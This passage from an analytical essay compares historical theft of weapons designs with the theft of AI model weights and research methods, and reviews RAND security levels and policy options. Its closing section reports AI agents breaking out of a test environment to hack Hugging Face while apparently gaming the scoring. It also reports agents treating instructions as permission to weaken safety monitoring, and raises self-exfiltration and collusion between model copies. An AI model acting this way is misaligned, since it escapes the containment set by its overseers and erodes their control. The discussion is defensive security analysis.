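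Few suppliers could afford this, and DoD expected only about 1,500 companies to need Level 3. DoD also left out some of the enhanced requirements, including a rule that two people must approve the most sensitive actions on a network. A similar rule might have stopped Wen Ho Lee from copying weapons files onto tapes by himself.

DoD program offices set the required cybersecurity level for each contract based on the sensitivity of its information. A supplier could therefore hold drawings from 50 contracts without having to meet the enhanced Level 3 requirements if no single contract was sensitive enough to require them, however valuable the drawings are together.

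## What stolen designs were worth to the states that took them

The harm from a breach depends partly on how much sooner the thief's program succeeds. If a machine shop's drawings would save a rival five years, DoD could easily justify making the shop spend $70,000 a year on security. The same requirement would be wasteful if the rival could never make the part, even with the drawings.

Nobody can observe how a program would have gone without the theft, so any figure for the time saved is an estimate. The evidence is best for the Soviet atomic bomb, because Russia later declassified many of the records and some of the scientists lived long enough to give interviews.

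### What the spies gave the Soviet bomb program

The stolen information did the Soviet Union little good for several years. In October 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project a year later. The historian David Holloway said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the project's leaders were asking for only about 400 more people as late as May 1945. Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima.

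By then Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. It answered some questions that Soviet physicists could not yet have studied themselves. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of material into another, but this fails with plutonium because its atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Los Alamos had discovered this only after it began designing such a weapon. The Soviets had no plutonium to test, but they learned from Fuchs that they would need implosion. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design team, told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

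Fuchs could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough for the project. A search team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the program, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes in the post *Why spy?* that spies passed on some information about how to produce plutonium and enriched uranium, but that the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves.

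The first Soviet reactor built to produce plutonium started up in June 1948, so the Soviets could not have tested a plutonium bomb much before 1949, however good their drawings were. The design Fuchs gave them therefore saved time only if Khariton's team would otherwise still have been working on implosion when the plutonium was ready. They probably would have been, since implosion had been one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos, but nobody can say how long they would have needed to solve it.

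Stolen information could also mislead. The American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that Fuchs gave the Soviets in 1948 turned out to be wrong. After receiving his account, Soviet officials set up two groups to study the problem. Yakov Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence. Igor Tamm's group, which did not, checked Zeldovich's design and concluded that it would not work. Andrei Sakharov, who worked under Tamm, then proposed the design that the Soviets tested in 1953.

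### Estimates of one to three years

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the minimum at 18 months. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, reported that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Since they tested one in 1949, this implies that intelligence saved them two or three years.

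These figures are close, but they are not independent measurements. The American officials did not have Soviet records, and later writers knew the earlier estimates. In 2018 Holloway said only that the Soviets would have gone more slowly without spies. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the material and repeated all the work.

The historian John Earl Haynes goes further in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, saying the Soviets needed only a fraction of the money, time and people that the Americans had used. The claims about time and people are hard to defend, because the Soviet crash program took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, and employed far more people. His claim that the Soviets would have built a bomb eventually, but that spying made it faster and cheaper, is easier to defend.

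One to three years is a reasonable range. The evidence that espionage helped is strong, while the evidence for any particular number is weak.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi explain why a detailed description of a bomb was not worth more. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to.

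Research reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes an example from an American warhead. Workers had to strip all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another metal to it. Engineers tried several instruments for judging when the surface was clean, but none was as good as a worker who could see it turn shiny and then slightly hazy. A spy could photograph every page of the instructions and still lack that worker's ability to judge the surface.

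MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if explicit knowledge were enough, a country with good drawings should be able to copy a bomb quickly. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Khariton first asked for 70 people for the Soviet design laboratory, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The physicists had little manufacturing experience, so the Soviet government brought in a senior mechanical engineer and another specialist to make the detonators fire simultaneously.

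Britain had a further advantage, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They still did not know how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and they could not stop the explosive lenses from shrinking unevenly as they cooled. In 1944 British planners had expected an atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Britain tested a bomb that year, after five years of work, and the design differed from the American original.

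The delays had other causes. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had just lost some 26 million people in the war. Britain had less money than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The delays of four and five years therefore do not measure how long each country spent recovering tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie also acknowledges evidence against a strong version of the argument. As far as he and Spinardi could establish, every country that followed the United States succeeded in its first atomic test, though only Britain's design team had worked closely with an earlier program. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, but nobody built it, so they never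 had to cast an explosive lens or machine plutonium. The experiment suggests that a small team can recreate the physics, but it did not test the manufacturing skills that gave Britain so much trouble.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis concludes that a program without tacit knowledge will probably cost more, fail more often at first and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. That conclusion fits these cases well. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's program because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device.

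### Why a stolen fighter design is hard to use

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) similarly argues that, for modern weapons in general, a country gains from copying only if it can acquire the necessary factories and skills fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads. Both conditions held a century ago. In 1905 Japan's navy relied mostly on British-made ships, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts.

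Gilli and Gilli argue that growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows even faster. With 300 parts there are about 45,000 possible pairs, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software adds to the difficulty. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

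Jet engines are their clearest example. A variation of a tenth of a millimeter in the gap around a rotating part can matter, and only a handful of companies in the world can make the most advanced engines. They add in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China has had trouble with engines for both its older J-15 fighter and the J-20, its first stealth fighter. Sandboxx's *Stolen stealth fighter* says designers intended the J-20 to have engines with about 44,000 pounds of thrust each. It entered production with Russian engines that had a quarter less thrust, and China later replaced those with comparable engines of its own.

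China is a good test of whether stolen files make copying easy. It could buy components and machine tools on the world market, and Gilli and Gilli say it has used cyber espionage more than any other country. If such copying were easy, China should have been able to match the American F-22 fighter quickly.

But China may have saved time even if it has not caught up. A country could steal a design, cut five years off its program and still be ten years behind. According to a published summary of Gilli and Gilli, imitation "no longer saves time or money," but the evidence on engines doesn't support a claim that strong. Their study also ends in 2018, before China had built most of its J-20s.

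### Aircraft that resemble American ones

The most successful copy of an American aircraft came from seized planes rather than stolen documents. In 1944 three B-29 bombers, among the most advanced aircraft of their time, landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviets kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29, and the result, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

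Tupolev's engineers could take apart a complete bomber, measure every piece and see how the pieces fitted together, which drawings might not have shown them. They still had to make substitutions in their copy, the Tu-4, which had Soviet engines and guns. American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch, while Soviet factories worked in millimeters. Copying the bomber probably saved the Soviets years, but the United States flew a jet bomber, the B-47, before the end of 1947. The case fits Gilli and Gilli's argument because they count Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could still copy weapons easily.

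China's Y-20 transport looks much like Boeing's C-17, whose files Su Bin's team stole. The dates suggest the theft helped less than the resemblance implies. The hackers entered Boeing's network in January 2010, and the Y-20 first flew in January 2013. Chinese engineers had started work well before the theft, and they could not have designed and built a large transport from nothing in three years. The stolen files could still have helped them solve particular problems or plan tests. But the files did not provide a modern engine, and the first Y-20s flew with an old Russian type.

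The J-20 has the same timing problem. China chose the basic design in 2008, according to Sandboxx. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes Gilli and Gilli on intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and the last two came after that choice. But China revised the J-20 significantly in 2014, when its engineers could have used whatever the hackers had found.

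James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, said espionage had improved the J-20 and saved China time and money, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*. Anderson probably had access to secret evidence, but he published none that would let outsiders check how much time China saved. The same article describes other ways China could have learned. China may have obtained pieces of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999, and Chinese workers picked up manufacturing skills at a McDonnell Douglas assembly plant in Shanghai, possibly including tacit knowledge that hackers cannot download.

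CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* offers indirect evidence from submarines. China made its nuclear submarines quieter in about half the time the United States and the Soviet Union had needed, although it tends to be slower in other advanced technologies. CSIS therefore thinks it is reasonable to suspect espionage, but a country that starts later can also catch up faster by learning from published research and buying better computers.

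China's progress since 2018 has weakened the claim that it cannot catch up. It displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and photographs of two new tailless combat aircraft appeared that December. Trimble notes in *The Weekly Debrief* that China has also fielded an air-to-air missile with a longer range than Raytheon's best, and a maneuvering hypersonic weapon before the United States had one. China cannot have copied a weapon that the United States had not yet fielded, though stolen research may have contributed. As with China's nuclear warheads, the public evidence does not show what China stole and what it invented.

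### Finding weaknesses without copying anything

A state can use stolen designs to counter a weapon without building one of its own. If its engineers learn which radar frequencies best detect a stealth aircraft, they can adjust their radars. Countering the aircraft this way takes far less time and industrial capacity than making one, so Gilli and Gilli's argument about copying gives little reassurance.

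The United States has benefited from the same kind of theft. From 1979 to 1985 Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, photographed secret documents for the CIA. The Air Force could use his information to design aircraft and jamming equipment that would defeat Soviet radars, rather than to copy them.

The undersea warfare files stolen in 2018 could help China counter American equipment. Chinese engineers might learn from the electronic warfare library which signals American crews can recognize. The owner of stolen designs can reduce such damage by changing the equipment, but only after discovering the theft. Late detection may therefore matter more when designs are used to counter equipment than when they are used to copy it, since copying takes years anyway.

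### How to measure the time gained

A simple formula makes it easier to compare thefts:

**time gained = time the thief would have needed alone − time needed to use what was stolen**

The time a state needed with a stolen design and the time it would have needed without it are both counted from the day of the theft. For the Soviet bomb, it makes sense to count from August 1945 instead, when Stalin began the crash program. The Soviets needed four years with the stolen design. If they would otherwise have succeeded in 1951 or 1952, they would have needed six or seven years alone, so the design saved them two or three years.

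The table applies the formula to two invented cases. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real engine or AI model.

| | Fighter engine drawings | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed alone | 15 years | 12 months |
| Time needed to use what was stolen | 12 years | 1 month |
| Time gained | 3 years | 11 months |
| Share of the work avoided | 20% | 92% |

The engine thief gains more time but waits 12 years for the first benefit, and the owner can spend those years developing a better engine. The thief who takes the weights gains less than a year but has a working model within a month, so the owner has almost no time to respond.

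The result depends heavily on the first number. A thief who could have bought or legally downloaded an equally good model four months later gains only three months by stealing the weights. An estimate of the harm should therefore account for every other way the thief could have obtained the same ability.

The formula also leaves out some of the harm. It does not count the money a state saved or the weaknesses it found by stealing a design, and a few months' lead may matter much more during a war than in peacetime.

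### Why weights are not blueprints

A blueprint tells an engineer what to make, whereas model weights are the finished product. Dennis describes a similar difference in biology. When researchers first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on an unusually skilled technician. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that researchers only have to learn to operate. Someone who steals weights likewise benefits from the developer's skill without having to learn it.

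A state that steals an AI model still needs suitable chips, software to run the model and people who can set it up. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, but a state with few advanced chips can run only a few copies at once or must run them slowly. A state with no suitable chips is in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in 1945, which had a bomb design but no plutonium.

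A stolen model, unlike a stolen aircraft manual, also gives the thief a shortcut to modified and new models. With some further training, engineers can remove its safeguards or adapt it to military work, and they can use its answers to help train a model of their own.

Stolen weights do not give the thief a full account of how the developer made the model. They do not include the training data, the code that processed it, the records of failed experiments, or the judgment of researchers who have learned which training runs to stop early. A state that wants a better model next year will need its own version of all these. In this respect, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about bombs also applies to AI.

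Their argument is weaker for AI because a capable model, unlike an engine drawing, can write code and carry out some of the research needed to build its successor. The thief may therefore recover part of the missing knowledge by using the stolen model. How much depends on how good the model is at AI research and how many copies the thief can run.

Stolen weights lose value as other models improve. A warhead built from a 1990s design would still destroy a city today, but a model that was the best available when it was stolen may soon be ordinary. How quickly the weights lose value depends on their use. A hacker who relies on an old model will find fewer vulnerabilities once defenders have used newer models to repair their software, but a model that can help someone make a dangerous weapon remains dangerous even after better models appear.

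## What carries over to AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models share only some of the features that determined how well weapons laboratories and defense contractors kept their secrets. Stolen model weights can be used almost immediately, so an AI developer has to rely more on preventing theft than a jet engine maker does.

| | Weapons laboratories | Defense contractors | Frontier AI companies |
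|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Three | More than 12,500 cleared facilities; up to 80,000 companies with CUI | A handful |
| Staff with access to secrets | Mostly US citizens | US citizens, for classified work | Many foreign nationals |
| Users of the product | The armed forces | Mainly the armed forces | Anyone with an account |
| Role of the government | Owner and almost the only customer | Often the main customer | One customer among many |
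| Time between generations | Decades | Years to decades | Months |
| Main secrets | Designs, test data and know-how | Drawings, software and know-how | Weights and research methods |

### Few companies to inspect, but little leverage over them

The biggest advantage in overseeing AI developers is that there are few of them. In 2025 DCSA had 329 field staff for more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or one person for every 38. An office with 30 inspectors could station three at each of ten AI companies. Mitch and colleagues also expect the small number of developers to allow closer and more tailored oversight. The best precedent is the full-time government inspector at Northrop's stealth bomber plant, where document control was much better than at Lockheed's.

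Finding inspectors who understand AI would be harder. AI companies also depend on cloud providers, chip makers and software vendors. Hackers have reached both defense contractors and NNSA through their suppliers, so the government would have to worry about many more companies than it inspected.

Buying power gives the government less leverage over AI developers than over defense contractors, because AI developers can more easily do without federal work. The government has not fully used the leverage it has. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that federal agencies could use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, even though the developers did not have to apply the full set of federal security controls to the systems on which they built the models.

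The electricity industry is a closer precedent. For years an industry group set voluntary reliability and security standards for the power grid, and some companies did not fully follow them. The group asked for stronger powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalize companies that broke the rules. Utilities had to comply whether or not they sold anything to the government.

### Who needs to see the weights

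*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) predicted that states would increasingly target AI developers. It cited the Manhattan Project as a case where an attempt to secure a complex system failed despite enormous stakes. It also noted that the paper describing GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access.

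The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for protecting research ideas than for protecting weights. Access rules could not hide the implosion design from Klaus Fuchs because he was helping to develop it. But nobody has to read a model's weights to improve it. Most researchers only need to run the model, and they can do that through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study that drew on interviews with 32 experts, RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Leslie Groves had no equivalent option on the Manhattan Project, because a physicist who used a secret also learned it.

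Research methods are much harder to protect, because an important improvement may take up only a few lines of code and an employee can explain it in conversation. Such improvements are also valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A thief who learned a year's worth of these improvements could get roughly three times as much out of the same chips.

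Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentation the central principle for protecting research methods. They identified 44 ways outsiders could obtain those methods. The experts they consulted thought approaches that exploit people, such as getting a talkative employee to reveal information, were highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. At the strictest levels of protection, researchers would work in isolated facilities, be vetted to government standards and accept limits on travel and communication.

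This revives the disagreement between Groves and Oppenheimer. The study predicts that protecting research methods will interfere with productive work more than protecting weights will. A company could therefore protect its weights strictly and its methods more loosely. The study allows for this approach, and it seems a sensible place to start.

### Researchers from abroad

Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants US AI companies to be able to adopt the strictest security. She said in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*) that a very high proportion of the companies' technical staff were not US citizens and that the companies could not replace them. Her figures were informal impressions, but if they are even roughly right, a rule that only citizens may work on secrets would not carry over to AI developers.

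The Manhattan Project also depended on foreign scientists. A rule restricting work to American citizens would have kept out Fuchs and the rest of the British Mission, but not Theodore Hall, David Greenglass or Oscar Seborer, who were all born in the United States. The mistake with Fuchs was to accept Britain's assurance without asking what it was based on.

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help AI companies vet their staff:

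- DCSA could investigate and clear people in sensitive jobs even if their work had no connection to a federal contract, but only US citizens would be eligible.
- The government could check for ties to foreign intelligence services without granting a clearance, and let the company decide what to do with the result. This could cover foreign nationals, but would require new legal authority.
- Companies could submit names for a pass-or-fail check against security databases. Chemical plants used to do this, and the checks found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

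The second option suits the industry best, but companies should not expect much from it, since Chi Mak and Greg Chung both passed government background checks. The checks could also do harm if they singled out one nationality. After the Wen Ho Lee case, distrust spread among Asian American staff at the laboratories. Similar distrust at an AI company could discourage employees from reporting suspicious approaches from abroad, and the company would need those reports.

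### Terabytes are easier to watch

RAND points out that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice or block an attempt to copy them. A company can strengthen this advantage by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The table shows how long various thefts would take over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, using assumed sizes for the research idea and the model.

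| Material | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea in a few lines of code | 1 kilobyte | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Wen Ho Lee's weapons files | 800 megabytes | 11 minutes |
| Boeing's C-17 files | 65 gigabytes | 14 hours |
| The Navy's undersea warfare files | 614 gigabytes | 5.7 days |
| Weights of a large model | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |

A limit on how fast data can leave the network would have done little for Los Alamos, but it could give an AI company more than two weeks to notice that someone was copying its weights. It would not stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, the way Lee carried out his tapes, and it would not protect research ideas.

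Selling a model to the public weakens the limit on outgoing data. Suppose users receive a trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments a model produces, and each takes about four bytes, so four terabytes of legitimate text would leave the company daily. That is twice the size of the model, so a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers would have more than enough room to send them all out. Strict limits therefore work best on computers that train models or store spare copies, which don't serve customers.

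Selling a model over the internet also prevents a company from keeping it on a separate network, which is the defense with the best record against remote hackers. The company can still isolate models it has not released.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for model weights according to the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the company could probably stop |
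|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The levels let a company and a government official discuss security in terms of which attackers it would stop. DoD's scores instead reflect the requirements a contractor says it meets. A claim to have reached level 3 is harder to check than a DoD score, because a company may never learn which attackers it has stopped.

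For each level, RAND described an example system that should roughly achieve it. It also listed urgent steps, most of which it thought companies could take within about a year. These included insider threat programs, realistic test attacks by outside experts, and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. Defense contractors' experience is a warning about insider threat programs. DoD has required contractors to have them for years, but many DCSA field staff consider them ineffective.

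Level 5 would take much longer. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. A company would need physical limits on how much data could leave, completely isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that runs the model but never releases its weights.

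In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, and that some were well behind. No public data can confirm this. She thought the work for level 5 needed to be done in one to two years, much faster than RAND's estimate.

None of the contractor programs shows that a private company can reliably reach level 5. NIST did not design its basic set of 110 security requirements to stop the best foreign intelligence services. The secrecy around the F-117 may be the closest thing to a success, but Lockheed, unlike AI developers, did not have to give millions of people access to its product.

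### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

Mitch and colleagues asked how to get companies to adopt such protections. They studied seven sets of security rules, or eight counting FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. From January through March 2025, they also conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The interviews are weak evidence of what AI companies would accept, because few of those interviewed worked at an AI company at the time and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

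The study identified four elements that every set of rules needs, and found examples of what happens when one is weak:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose.
- **Security requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
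- **Verification.** Health care providers at first assessed themselves. When the government began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations.
- **Enforcement.** Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties and usually gave companies time to fix problems.

The defense programs have had similar trouble with capacity and verification, as the backlog of DCSA inspections and the suspension of CMMC's outside assessments show. This makes the four elements more convincing, although they are a better guide to how rules fail than to how much theft those rules prevent.

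The study then outlined four options for AI. The security ratings in the table are its own.

| Option | Who must comply | Main penalty | Expected security | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | Developers of high-risk models | Fines or suspended operations | High | Nuclear plant licensing |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that supply federal agencies | Lost federal business | Medium | FedRAMP, NISP |
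| Industry certification | Developers that join | Lost certificate and bad publicity | Medium-low | Payment card standards |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | DCISE, NSA's free services |

The ratings are judgments about legal power and coverage, because the researchers had too little public data to compare how well existing rules work. A "high" rating therefore means that the government could demand more from more companies, whether or not similar rules have prevented more theft.

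Mandatory standards would give the government the most leverage. In the study's example, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. Taxpayers covered nearly all the cost of the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos, but an AI company would pay for its own failures, so even a modest fine would add to a large loss.

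Improvements in training efficiency could quickly undermine the same option. The study suggests sorting models into tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶. Suppose a developer needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If efficiency keeps improving at the historical rate, an equally capable model will need only half as many eight months later and will fall into the middle tier. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but DoD's record of updating its rules is not encouraging, since its contractors still follow a version of the NIST requirements that NIST replaced in 2024.

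The NISP's detailed rules suit safes and paper documents because these change slowly. The approach the government once used for chemical plants fits AI better. The government set the result a plant had to achieve, the plant proposed how to achieve it, and officials reviewed the proposal. This approach needs skilled reviewers, but the government might be able to find enough because there are only a handful of AI companies.

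### Military-grade protection, certification or cooperation

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues for the strictest approach in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), comparing AI developers to private nuclear facilities. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of the riskiest models would use government-audited data centers and employ only people with clearances. The government would classify these models and the methods for building them. Arnold would identify them partly by what they can do, such as make strategic plans. This avoids the problem with counting operations, but capabilities are harder to measure.

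Arnold's strongest argument is that prosecution comes too late. In March 2024, the Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Thiergart put the number of documents at more than 500. In the defense cases, investigators took years to identify most of the spies and hackers, and a thief could use a stolen model long before a trial.

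The record also supports isolated networks and short access lists, but it offers weaker support for clearances and classification. Los Alamos had both in 2000, when two hard drives disappeared, and in 2006, when an employee took files home on USB drives. Secrecy can also shield bad management from criticism, as it did with the Navy's A-12. Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, does not think AI needs a full equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

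Supporters of certification argue that companies take rules more seriously when they help write them, and that they know better than officials which measures work. But the MORSE case showed that defense companies can badly overstate their own security. An industry group would therefore need independent auditors and a willingness to publish bad results. Mitch and colleagues warn that publishing them could discourage companies from joining.

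In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favored requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and plans, but Arnold considered disclosure inadequate against spies. Amodei moved closer to Arnold's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he called for a law that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the companies.

Voluntary cooperation would probably work better for AI than it has for defense suppliers. DCISE has attracted fewer than 2 percent of eligible companies, and many of those eligible have no one to act on a warning. The leading AI developers have money and security staff. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere. The evaluators of the 2011 pilot found much the same. The expert wanted more help with strategic questions, such as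 how seriously foreign states are trying to steal models.

The best precedent for this kind of help is the NSA's December 2012 tip, which let the FBI and a defense contractor stop a theft the same day. Because there are so few AI developers, officials could know in advance whom to call. Such help would still leave each company free to decide how much to spend on security, which is the main weakness of the voluntary approach.

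Thiergart wants the highest level of security but doubts that the government's usual methods can achieve it. She argues that clearances take too long, that strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and that leading engineers would refuse to move to a data center in the desert. She would instead reward companies that reach the higher levels, for example with cheaper electricity.

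Several Manhattan Project scientists thought that compartmentalizing information had wasted time. But the project persuaded leading scientists to move to a fenced site in the desert, and it built a bomb in under four years. It did this by letting scientists talk freely inside the fence, which also helped the spies. AI companies would face the same trade-off between open discussion and secrecy, but their staff would not have a war as a reason to accept the restrictions.

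### Three tests in late 2026

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) described an intrusion by the security startup Cathedral. Its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached sales, personnel and IT information, including meeting notes, salaries and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had cut off access the same day, and had found that nobody reached its model weights or source code.

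If Anthropic's account is right, keeping the weights separate from ordinary business systems limited the damage, as separate networks seem to have done for defense contractors. The intrusion is not a full test of that separation, because the public accounts do not show whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights.

The exposed information could still be valuable to a spy. Research ideas can leak through messages and meeting notes, and salary records could help a foreign service decide whom to approach. Greenglass gave the Soviets a list of possible recruits, and Su Bin's team started with a spreadsheet of about 80 names.

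A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company added a camera, which recorded an engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI also used its own models to help trace the device. The FBI arrested the engineer nine days after the discovery, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data.

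Prosecutors have not said publicly what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. But the alleged method fits the warning by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that research ideas can leak through conversation. Guarding the weights would not have helped. DoD's special access programs are a better precedent, since their rules let people discuss program secrets only in rooms that DoD has accredited. The engineer had no authority to use the conference room, according to the complaint, but cameras recorded him near it about six times in September.

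OpenAI said the engineer had planted the device only a few days before it was found. If so, the company detected this threat far sooner than investigators caught most of the spies in the defense cases. But one quick detection is weak evidence of the average detection time, because nobody knows how many other devices or thieves have gone unnoticed.

The third test was whether to slow down for security. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Groves, by contrast, usually accepted security risks to keep the bomb on schedule.

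Anthropic's delay is evidence that competition does not always prevent AI companies from putting security first. It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough, because rivals did not have to stop and Anthropic could resume at any time. Outsiders also have no good way to check how much safer the weights became.

### When the secret can act by itself

Unlike a warhead design, an AI model might leave a secure facility without anyone taking it, because it can use computers, write code and send messages. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them. Hundreds of the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

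No public report shows that these agents copied their own weights. But the incident gives developers a reason to guard against their models as well as protect them. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that companies should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat.

Many defenses against human insiders do not transfer to AI models. A model has no debts for an investigator to find, and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter it. A two-person rule for sensitive actions provides little protection if both approvers are copies of the same model, since they may make the same mistake or collude. Soviet intelligence usually kept its sources apart so that one could not expose another, but the OpenAI agents found ways to communicate.

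Controls that do not depend on the insider's motives carry over better to AI agents. A company can give each agent access only to the files its task requires, keep records that the agent cannot change, and have a person approve large data transfers. A limit on outgoing data slows down both a hacker and a model trying to copy itself.

Agents must not be able to change these controls. OpenAI reported in October that its agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Two Los Alamos employees similarly undermined a control in 2004 when they falsified the inventory meant to reveal missing disks.

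Thiergart thinks strong containment could hold a far more intelligent system for a while, but not forever. Companies will be tempted to loosen containment long before it fails, because an agent that helps build the next model needs access to the code and computers used to build it. Fuchs likewise had broad access because his work required it.
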